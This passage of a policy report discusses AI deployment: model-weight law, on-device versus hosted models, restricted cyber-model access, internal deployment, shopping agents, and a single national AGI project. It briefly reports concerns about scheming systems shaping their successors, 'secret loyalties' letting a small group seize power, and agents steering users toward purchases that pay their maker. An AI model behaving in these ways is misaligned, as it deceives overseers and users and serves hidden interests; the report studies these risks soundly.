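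*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and AISI notes that some safety research is impossible without them. A court could see publishing them as a way for scientists to communicate.

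Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are speech and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway. This seems sensible, because such a system could survive however the courts ruled. Mark and Scher also think an approval system with such safeguards would probably be lawful even if weights were speech.

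American users might be able to challenge a ban on Chinese weights on free speech grounds, though Moonshot, as a foreign company, would have little standing to do so. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people write to the Post Office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, because the requirement interfered with their right to receive it. If weights are speech, Americans who want to download Moonshot's Kimi models could make a similar argument.

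## Will people use it on a company's servers or on their own devices?

Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi models, but very few people own a computer that can run the largest ones. Most people who use a big open model therefore reach it through a company's servers, as they would a closed one. Memory is the main obstacle to running a model at home, but speed, battery life and price matter too. Developers of closed models also have reasons to keep the weights on their own servers.

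### How much memory a model needs

A computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights, also called parameters, in its working memory while the model runs. The memory they take up is

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because a byte is eight bits. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits but can round it to four, with some loss of quality. At four bits, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB.

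| Parameters | Example | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Apple's smaller on-device model | 6 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | Pluralis-8B, approximately | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 20 billion | Apple's larger on-device model | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| 72 billion | Covenant-72B | 144 GB | 36 GB |
| 1 trillion | Moonshot's Kimi K2, approximately | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |

Most recent phones have 8 to 16 GB of memory and most laptops have 16 to 32 GB. The operating system and other apps share it, and the model needs extra room for the conversation, so a 3-billion-parameter model can require a device with 8 GB, the minimum given in Covebase's *Apple Foundation Models*. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB for nearly $10,000. It could barely hold a trillion parameters at four bits each, with 12 GB left for everything else.

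Apple has partly worked around the memory limit. Its larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, which the phone keeps in flash storage. When a request arrives, a small part of the model picks the other parts that are relevant, and the phone copies only those into working memory. Between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time, so at four bits each they take up at most 2 GB. Many large models also use only some of their parameters for each token, but they choose a new set every time, and flash storage is too slow for that. A phone that reads 4 GB a second from storage needs half a second to load 2 GB, which is tolerable once per request but not for every token.

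More memory would help people run AI on their own devices, but memory chips are scarce in 2026. Data centre operators and phone makers are competing for the same factories, and the operators can usually pay more because each of their chips serves many people. People with cheap phones can still use AI through a website, so the shortage favours hosted services.

### Speed, energy and price

To produce one token, a chip has to read every active weight from memory, so

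tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

A good phone reads about 60 GB a second from memory, so a model with 4 GB of active weights can write at most 15 tokens a second on it. That is faster than most people read. But a reasoning system might write 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps before it answers, and at that speed the user would wait 11 minutes.

Long tasks would also drain the battery. A phone that draws 5 watts while running a model would empty a 15 watt-hour battery in three hours. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand copies working on parts of it. Such work will stay in data centres for a long time.

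Which option is cheaper depends on how much people use a model. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. Someone who used 10,000 output tokens a day would pay about $146 a year, far less than the price of a computer with 512 GB of memory. A business that used a million a day would pay $14,600 a year, enough to make running an open model on its own machine worth considering.

Privacy is the best reason to run a model locally, since a request that never leaves the device can't leak from a server. Hospitals and law firms may accept a weaker model in return for that privacy. Local models also work without an internet connection. Developers of closed models have a reason to keep them on servers, because a skilled owner could extract the weights from a device and copy them. Anthropic would probably keep Fable 5.2 on servers even if a phone could hold it.

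### Phones that pass hard requests to a server

Companies now combine the two, running some AI models on people's devices and others on servers. In June 2026 Apple introduced five models, two for its devices and three for servers. The phone handles simpler tasks such as dictation and sends harder requests to Apple's Private Cloud Compute system. The most capable model, which Apple uses for complex reasoning and for tasks that involve using other software, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple’s new Foundation Models explained*.

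Apple's own tests suggest that its server models are improving faster than its on-device models. Its graders preferred the 2026 version of the small on-device model on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 version on 23.3%. For the main server model, the figures were 64.7% and 8.7%. The 2025 server model may just have been a weak starting point, though.

Apple depends on Google for more than data centres. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) describes the new Siri as running on a custom version of Google's Gemini. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, rejected the idea that Siri is Gemini under another name. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, he told reporters that no code from the Gemini app runs on iPhones and that Siri contains nothing from Google Assistant. Apple says it "custom-built" the models "in collaboration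 with Google". These accounts are consistent if Google provided much of the underlying technology and Apple adapted it.

Phone makers can control how people reach AI without building it themselves. Apple decides which requests leave the phone and what happens to them. But it chose to work with a company that already had a frontier model, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world and had years to build its own. Samsung has used Gemini in its Galaxy phones since 2024.

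### New devices for AI

OpenAI is trying to reach people without going through a phone maker. Its first device will be a movable smart speaker without a screen, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026). It may use cameras, sensors and personal data to offer help before anyone asks. In July, OpenAI planned to show it in 2026 and sell it in 2027. In August, Bloomberg reported that it would be doughnut-shaped and cost more than $300, according to Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* That article also mentions a legal dispute with Apple.

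A $300 speaker won't have hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so OpenAI will almost certainly run its best models on servers and use the speaker as a microphone, camera and voice. The customer would own the device but not the AI. An earlier AI device, the $699 Humane AI Pin, sent its requests to Humane's servers and lost nearly all its functions in 2025, when the company sold its technology to HP and switched the servers off.

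### Giving the strongest models to selected users

Hosting a model lets a company choose its users as well as charge them. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Google, which competes directly with Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

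Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted the partners to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic also had no safeguards good enough to block misuse by the public, and it planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By the autumn an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Mythos 5 on one test of finding software flaws. A restricted release seems to give defenders a head start of months.

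OpenAI took a broader approach, which it calls trusted access. It began a pilot in February, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it added tiers that gave more powerful tools to users who passed stricter checks. The top tier unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security tasks than the ordinary model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this approach with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5.4-Cyber in a limited preview on 7 May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

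Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, which it introduced in October:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
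| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and accept the programme's terms. An individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want the higher tiers must also show evidence of their expertise and attest to strict security controls. Anthropic then relaxes its filters for approved users, usually keeps records of what they do, and can narrow or withdraw access if it finds that they have broken its policies. It reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government.

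According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as were earlier versions. When a Fable user asks about something the filters flag as dangerous, a weaker model often answers instead. Outside cybersecurity and biology, Fable users lose very little. On one test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 74.6%.

Access can be narrower still, with customers seeing only the model's results. Since August, large customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws and suggested repairs. They can't give the model other instructions, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) presents this arrangement as much safer than direct access. That is reasonable, but a published repair can still help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on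 Firefox showed.

These schemes give AI companies a new kind of power, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out, because security firms without access now compete against firms that have it. *Research and News* from IAPS, the think tank that ran the forecasting workshop, lists three policies for such tools: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default. Mythos Preview began close to denial by default, and the October tiers are an example of managed access. Some selection seems justified for tools this dangerous, but the companies choosing who gets access also sell their own security products.

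### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is the most restricted channel. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that developers would keep more and more of their best models in-house.

A company might keep a model to itself mainly because the model could do the work of AI researchers, its scarcest and most valuable workers, and so start the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe. Releasing the model would give competitors the same help, and they could also distil it. Stix and colleagues thought companies might eventually cut back their public releases for this reason.

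In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a view on whether labs would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected the labs to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more mixed answers. One participant predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it for themselves, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

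So far the delays seem to last months. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. Mythos Preview's first partners had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it. The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, two months after the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The total delay was about three months.

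AI can now improve a lot in three months. Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9%. The index measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects to a professional standard. If Anthropic had kept the newer model to itself, its staff would have had an assistant that succeeded on these projects more than twice as often as the one its customers used.

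The need for revenue limits how far companies can go in withholding their best models. Anthropic, for example, needs income from customers to pay for the compute it has already promised to buy. Selling a filtered or smaller version while keeping the full model in-house would bring in most of the revenue and preserve most of the research advantage. A gap of several months between internal use and public release is therefore more likely than a complete end to public releases. The gap could widen if AI speeds up research so much that staying ahead is worth more than sales.

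Outsiders are unlikely to notice problems with a model they can't use. Stix and colleagues worry most about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming system that did AI research could influence its successors before anyone caught it. They also worry that a company could gain enormous power without the public knowing. They recommend tests for scheming before internal use, limits on which staff can use a model and for what, an oversight board, and confidential reports to government.

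Regulators have started to ask for reports on models that companies use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cite reporting duties in California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice. They want developers to describe an internal model's abilities, uses and safeguards, and who is responsible for it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules are incomplete, partly because a company can describe everyday use of a model as "research", which is often exempt. Spies can also steal unreleased models, and IAPS argues that such theft is a greater danger to American interests than anything involving public models.

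### What a provider can do after release

A developer may discover a dangerous ability or a flaw in a model months after releasing it. How the developer can respond depends mostly on where the model's weights are.

| Channel | Monitor use | Correct a fault | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted service | Yes, within its privacy rules | For everyone at once | Yes |
| Trusted access | Yes, for each verified customer | For everyone at once | From one customer or from all |
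| Finished results only | Yes, and users can't prompt the model | For everyone at once | Yes |
| Copy on a customer's closed network | No | Only by supplying a new version | No, except through the contract |
| Closed model on a phone | Very little | Through a software update | Through an update, if the owner installs it |
| Open weights | No | Only by publishing a new version | No |
| Internal use | Yes, but outsiders see little | Yes | Yes |

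Anthropic has used all the powers that hosting gives it. It changed Fable 5's biology filters after release because they blocked too many harmless questions, and it withdrew the model in June when the government ordered it to cut off foreigners. It could not change or withdraw the copies of Claude on the Defense Department's closed networks.

Cloud companies have some of these powers too, since they host other developers' models. The Cairo Review suggests they may become unofficial regulators, because Amazon's warning to officials led to the June order.

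Monitoring for misuse conflicts with privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' requests for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. Apple promises that its servers store nothing and that even Apple can't see the requests, so it can't later investigate how someone used the service. Anthropic is working on a compromise for businesses, in which automated checks run on records that stay in the customer's own storage. If it works, hosted services could offer some of the privacy that now attracts people to local models while still being able to stop misuse.

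## Will agents act for people, and who will control them?

A company that hosts a model can monitor its use or withdraw the model. Shops and banks also have some control over agents, because agents log in to other companies' websites and spend their users' money. Most people who use AI to shop still pay for things themselves.

### How an agent carries out a task

Four parties are involved when someone asks an agent to buy a pushchair: the user, the website, the model maker that trained the model, and the operator that runs the software around it. One company can be both model maker and operator, as Meta is for its agent, Muse. The task has five steps:

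1. Instruction: the user states a goal and some limits, such as a folding pushchair for under $300. The operator's software adds its own standing instructions and sends everything to the model.
2. Permissions: the user lets the agent into an account. A password gives the agent all the powers the user has. A token, which is a digital key for certain actions only, is safer and easier to cancel.
3. Tool calls: the model asks for an action, such as opening a page. The operator's software does it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. In Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next, according to a court opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI lawsuits.
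4. Payment or signature: the agent commits the user. The payments company Stripe gives agents one-time card numbers and asks the user to approve each payment, as Shopifreaks' *Stripe expands Agentic Commerce Suite to Google’s AI Mode and Gemini app* (2026) reported.
5. Record: the operator, the shop and the bank each keep a log, which they need if the user later complains.

| Step | Model maker | Operator | Website | User |
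|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Can train the model to refuse | Can block the request | No control | Can decide not to ask |
| Permissions | Little control | Chooses what access to request | Can refuse a token or ban password sharing | Can withhold or cancel access |
| Tool calls | Can cut off a hosted model | Can halt the software or ask for confirmation | Can block an agent it recognises | Can stop an agent they are watching |
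| Payment or signature | Can train the model to ask first | Can cap spending | Can reject the order | Can refuse approval |
| Record | May hold some logs | Holds the fullest log | Can cancel or refund | Can dispute the charge |

Users have the most control over a shopping agent before it starts and when it pays. Few will watch every click in between, since that would take as long as doing the shopping themselves. The bank or card company can also refuse a payment.

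Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes an 11-step purchase with probability

0.95<sup>11</sup> ≈ 57%

At 99% a step, this rises to 90%. By coincidence, agents also succeeded 57% of the time in a test that Visa ran in autumn 2026, described in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Visa sent each of 22 agents on 15 trips to buy a TV, a laptop or a hair appliance. Many of the failures happened because the agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't ask obvious questions, such as whether the TV had to work with a games console, rather than because they clicked the wrong button.

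### Whose interests does the agent serve?

Agents that belong to a model company, such as Muse and ChatGPT, are cheap or free for users but expensive to run. Meta is counting on purchase fees to cover the cost of Muse, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Muse might find two equally good pushchairs, one for $250 from a shop that pays a 4% fee and one for $240 from a shop that pays nothing. Meta would earn $10 if the user bought the first one, but the user would pay $10 more than necessary. There is no public evidence that Muse steers people toward products that earn Meta a fee, but users would find it very hard to notice if it did.

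These companies also want payments to happen inside their own products. A commentator in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* points out that OpenAI would then know which of ChatGPT's answers led to a sale. That information is valuable to anyone who charges shops for referrals or advertising.

Shops, banks, employers and phone makers also supply agents, usually to protect an existing business. Wahba cites a consulting firm's estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion of extra sales in 2025. Walmart reported that people who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 35% more per order than the average customer, though people planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help. A shop's agent can be very good at finding things in that shop, but the shop has no reason to have it mention that a competitor is cheaper.

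A bank's agent helps the bank keep its customers. An employer pays for its agents, gives them company accounts and is usually responsible for what they do, so the agents will follow company policy over an employee's wishes. Phone makers earn most of their money from devices, which gives them less reason to steer purchases, although they could charge other companies to be the default.

In the third arrangement, the user runs an agent on an open-weight model, with software such as OpenClaw. Nobody earns a fee from the agent's choices, so it is the most likely to serve the user's interests. But nobody is paid to keep it secure, refund mistakes or negotiate access to shops, and its model will usually be some months behind the best hosted ones. Most people will probably accept a free agent with a conflict of interest instead, as they did with search engines.

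### How far delegation has gone

Agents have become much better at paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, in October 2025, and the best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. The computing capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (2026) that the chips sold to date could run 4.6 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier, though it expects growth to slow.

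Shopping agents are growing fast from almost nothing. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from the fraud prevention company Forter, reports 197 times as many agent orders in Forter's network over the Black Friday period as in the 2025 peak season. The average agent order was worth $218, compared with $98 for orders people placed directly. Muse, which Meta launched in September, placed 53% of the agent orders, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

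The totals are still tiny. Agents placed about one order in 6,150, or 0.016% (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders over the weekend, 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments it processed over the same weekend in 2025. The head of Accenture Song, a marketing consultancy, said agents made less than 1% of American purchases and could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Reaching 10% from Manic's figure would take a 600-fold increase, and another 197-fold increase in a year would bring the share to only about 3%. I put the chance that agents reach 10% by the end of 2027 at under one in ten.

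People seem happy to take advice from AI but reluctant to let it act. More than half of American adults have used AI for a shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions, according to Wahba. In a Deloitte survey, 83% of bank customers said they would feel anxious about an agent acting on their finances without approval. Paid work is easier to delegate because the client can inspect the result before accepting it, whereas a wrong bank transfer may be irreversible. Some people also enjoy shopping and have little use for an agent that does it for them.

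CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported in October that major American banks were finding agents they had never vetted inside customers' accounts, often because customers had shared their passwords against the bank's terms.

### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, has been trying to keep Perplexity's Comet off its site since 2025. It put up a technical barrier on 19 August that year, and Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted by PPC Land. Perplexity also declined to have Comet identify itself to websites, a step that would have let Amazon block it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

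In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Amazon had a strong precedent. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Facebook shut out the company Power Ventures even though users had willingly shared their logins with it, according to Jones Day (2026).

The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August, holding that when someone sends Comet to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, agreed that the user operates the tool. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

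The ruling may protect some agents better than others. Comet runs in a browser on the user's own computer, and Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions. An agent that logged in from its maker's data centre would look more like Power Ventures. The decision covered only the preliminary injunction, so Amazon could still win the case.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It had begun blocking Muse the evening before, with a message that unauthorised agents break the conditions its customers agreed to. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

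Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also says agents should respect a shop's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Asking agents to identify themselves seems reasonable, because a shop can't investigate fraud by a visitor it mistakes for a person. But websites have never had the right to choose their customers' browser, and a shop that can identify agents can also block them. Amazon has a motive to do so, because it has its own assistants and a large advertising business to protect.

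Amazon's strategy makes sense for a company that people already visit first. Its competitors have more to gain from agents that compare shops. Walmart has made a deal with Google involving Gemini, and Target sells through ChatGPT. If agents bring them many customers, Amazon will be under pressure to make deals too.

### Protocols and who governs them

Agents and websites could avoid some of these fights by agreeing on a protocol, a shared format for requests and replies. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, in 2024. In December 2025 it gave the protocol to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. American Banker's *Where AI in banking is running into roadblocks* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol as a "common language". American Express and dozens of other payment companies support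 it. OpenAI and Stripe developed a competing standard for checkout, and Visa has its own programme.

Google's protocol relies on signed instructions called mandates. The user signs a statement of what the agent may buy, the shop signs the contents of the basket, and the payment company receives proof that the two match. If the user's limit was $300 and the basket costs $400, everyone can see that the agent overspent. The method can't settle a dispute over a vague instruction, such as "a good pushchair".

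Anyone can read an open protocol, but a company can still control how people use it. The operator of a popular agent decides which shops appear in it, and the company that owns the wallet decides which agents can pay. A neutral foundation can prevent one company from changing the protocol to suit itself, but it can't make Amazon accept Muse. Protocols also aren't widely used yet. In the week of Black Friday, only 20% of agent orders on Forter's network used one, and the rest went through checkouts designed for people.

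### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake?

In November, several major American banks told customers that they would bear the loss if their AI agent made a mistake or a criminal hacked it (Collins, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, 2026). Regulators are now looking at whether this is unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

The law was not written with agents in mind. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, banks must refund most of what a thief takes from an account electronically if the customer reports it promptly. But if a customer gives someone else access to the account, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. It is unclear whether an agent counts as such a person, or what happens if a criminal takes control of it. A bank's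 terms can't take away rights the act gives customers.

American Express, by contrast, is extending its purchase protection to purchases made by agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The company earns a fee when a cardholder buys something, so it earns more when agents buy more, and it checks that the user intended the purchase. A bank earns little from a transfer and could lose the whole amount.

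Liability affects how much people will delegate. Using an agent is worthwhile if

v > p × L

where v is the value of the time saved, p is the chance of a serious mistake and L is the loss the user would bear. An agent that saves $2 worth of time by paying a $5,000 bill isn't worth using if it sends the money to the wrong place once in a thousand times, because the expected loss is $5. If the bank or operator covered the loss, L would be close to zero and the same agent would be useful. Insurance could therefore increase delegation as much as better models do.

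### Will agents replace apps and websites?

Starbucks, Lowe's and Zillow built a presence inside ChatGPT in spring 2026, according to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*. But less than 1% of retailers' web traffic came from assistants in a study that Wahba cites. Most agent orders still go through ordinary web pages, so the agents placing them can't replace shops' websites.

An agent can replace a company's app or website, but not the business behind it. Someone who orders coffee through ChatGPT never opens the Starbucks app, but Starbucks still needs a menu, prices, staff and a payment system. This seriously threatens companies that make money from page views, such as news sites and comparison services. Banks and shops would survive as suppliers but know less about their customers. Routine purchases and form-filling will probably move to agents first, while people keep using apps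 for things they enjoy or want to check themselves.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services rather than a single agent with its own long-term goals. Each service would have a limited task, budget and deadline, and some would develop other services. Together they could do anything a general agent could, and people could inspect and replace each one separately.

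The writer Gwern Branwen made the main argument against this kind of view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that acts on its own is faster than one that waits for a person to approve each step, so competition favours agents. An agent can also become more capable by choosing which information to gather and what to practise.

Drexler was mostly wrong about the models. Companies train one general model and use it for translation, programming and shopping, because they then pay for development only once. His account is a better fit for how companies use these models. A large job may involve hundreds of copies of one model, each with a narrow task, and an agent that books a trip calls separate services for flights, hotels and payment.

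Control depends less on the number of models than on whether people give one assistant access to everything. A business that buys answers through an API can switch models easily, but someone whose agent holds their passwords, cards and years of preferences would find it much harder to switch, unless they could take all of this with them. If each person ends up with one assistant, the company that owns it will have some influence over most of what that person buys and reads, even if hundreds of separate services do the work.

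## What changes if one project builds it instead of several?

People who dislike one company's agent can usually switch to another's, but they would lose that option if a single organisation trained all the strongest models. Some writers on AI policy still want the United States to combine its leading labs, mainly because they think one project would be safer and easier to guard.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one Western AGI project with having several. They define centralization as merging the Western projects, or closing all but the leader, so that only one project does pre-training. They treat "Western" as roughly the same as "American".

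### Racing at home and with China

A lab with competitors close behind it can't easily stop to fix a safety problem. Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence. A single project would end the race between American companies, though teams inside it might still compete.

Replacing several competing AI projects with one might improve safety less than it first seems. The government could regulate the race between companies instead, and competition has some safety benefits. Companies look for flaws in each other's products, and some publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

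The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can afford to slow down, so pooling American compute could make a pause easier by lengthening the lead. Suppose three equal labs merged and put three times as much compute into one training run. Korinek and Vipra's growth rate for training compute (4.1-fold a year) and Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms (sixfold) together imply growth of about 25-fold a year in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms. Tripling the compute would then be worth

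log 3 ÷ log 25 ≈ 0.34 years, or about four months

Merging the American labs would bring a useful gain, but only once. China could cancel it by merging its own labs, and bureaucracy or a narrower range of ideas could erase it. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had created to beat China would be hard to pause even with a comfortable lead. Nobody has good estimates of these effects. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the two countries.

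Commenters on the LessWrong post *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* disagreed about whether a merged project would be faster. One argued that centralization would slow progress enormously, as it had in fusion research, where one faction won most of the government money for very large reactors and alternative designs got too little funding. Another replied that fusion had instead been waiting for better magnets and electronics. A slower project would make it harder to beat China but leave more time to make AI safe.

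### Who would hold the power

Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentration of power. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no rival with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president could be deeply involved in one project but not in six companies.

A particular concern is "secret loyalties", meaning hidden biases in an AI system towards its developers or a small group. Such a system might give subtly slanted advice, or obey the group in a crisis. If every ministry and army unit used the same model, a few people could use it to seize power permanently. The outside experts who might find the bias would mostly work for competitors, and a single project would have no competitors.

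Ordinary users would probably get worse access too. Companies sell their best models partly because customers would otherwise go elsewhere. A monopoly might have an even stronger reason to sell, since it could charge far more than its costs, but it could probably sell an older model at a high price and keep the best for itself. Companies already do a mild version of this when they use a model internally for months before release.

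Careful design could reduce these dangers. The project might do only pre-training and safety testing, and let more than five companies adapt and sell its models. The law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But the government could later drop these rules, whereas competition doesn't depend on officials keeping them. After the Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, the company still had other customers and the department had other suppliers. With a single project, officials who disliked its managers could replace them.

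Having several companies build advanced AI doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed, because one could automate its research and leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a runaway leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew 25-fold a year, those models would be about nine months behind its best one. Most estimates already put open-weight models closer to the frontier than that, so the rule would matter mainly if their developers stopped publishing weights.

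They tentatively conclude that centralization would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

### Is one project easier to protect?

The objections on security are the hardest to answer. If each of n projects has an independent chance p of losing its weights to a thief, the chance that at least one does is

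1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

| Number of projects | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 33% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% | 55% | 75% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 70% | 88% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% | 91% | 98% |

One reader on LessWrong supposed that a thief has a 50% chance of stealing a model from a single project. If the thief had to split their effort among three companies, the chance of success at each might fall to 33%, but the chance of stealing from at least one would be 70%. For the three together to be as safe as the single project, each would have to cut its risk to about 21%. As long as the companies' models are about equally good, stealing any one of them is nearly as useful as stealing the best.

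The authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and they expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects very strongly. They also thought a merged project might be harder to guard than the comparison suggests, because spies would have more people to recruit if, for example, three labs with 100 staff each became a national project with 1,000.

Another reader said the fair comparison is between projects with equally capable models. Those models would be equally worth stealing, so the better-guarded project would be safer. The authors answered that the decision to centralize would itself convince Beijing that AGI was decisive, and that Beijing would then try much harder to steal the weights.

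Security probably favours a single project, though by less than the table implies. The formula assumes that the companies' defences fail independently, but if the government set the same standards for all of them, their defences would succeed or fail together. Stealing a model would also gain a thief a few months at most while open-weight models are only months behind. Security would matter much more if one lab had a long lead.

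### Could regulation do the same job?

The table is also consistent with a different objection. One reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are misaligned systems, meaning systems with goals their developers didn't intend. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that several good ones couldn't undo, fewer draws are better. At a 5% risk per project, six projects would have a 26% chance of producing at least one misaligned system.

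One author replied that one responsible lab among several could improve everyone's chances. It might find a reliable way to align AI, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking systems, which would push the others to take more care. More projects also mean more attempts at a solution. The author still thought the balance could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

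The number of projects is also a poor measure of how many risks developers take. A company can train several frontier models a year, so one project that trained six would take as many risks as six that trained one each. Merging the labs would reduce these risks only if the merged project trained fewer models, and a regulator could limit training runs without a merger.

The reader expected such regulation to go badly, and said that even if it worked, it would amount to centralization because one body would decide who trains what. This is partly a dispute about words, but regulation differs from a single project. A regulator can block training runs, but it doesn't hold the weights or sell the model, and it can't use the model to increase its own power.

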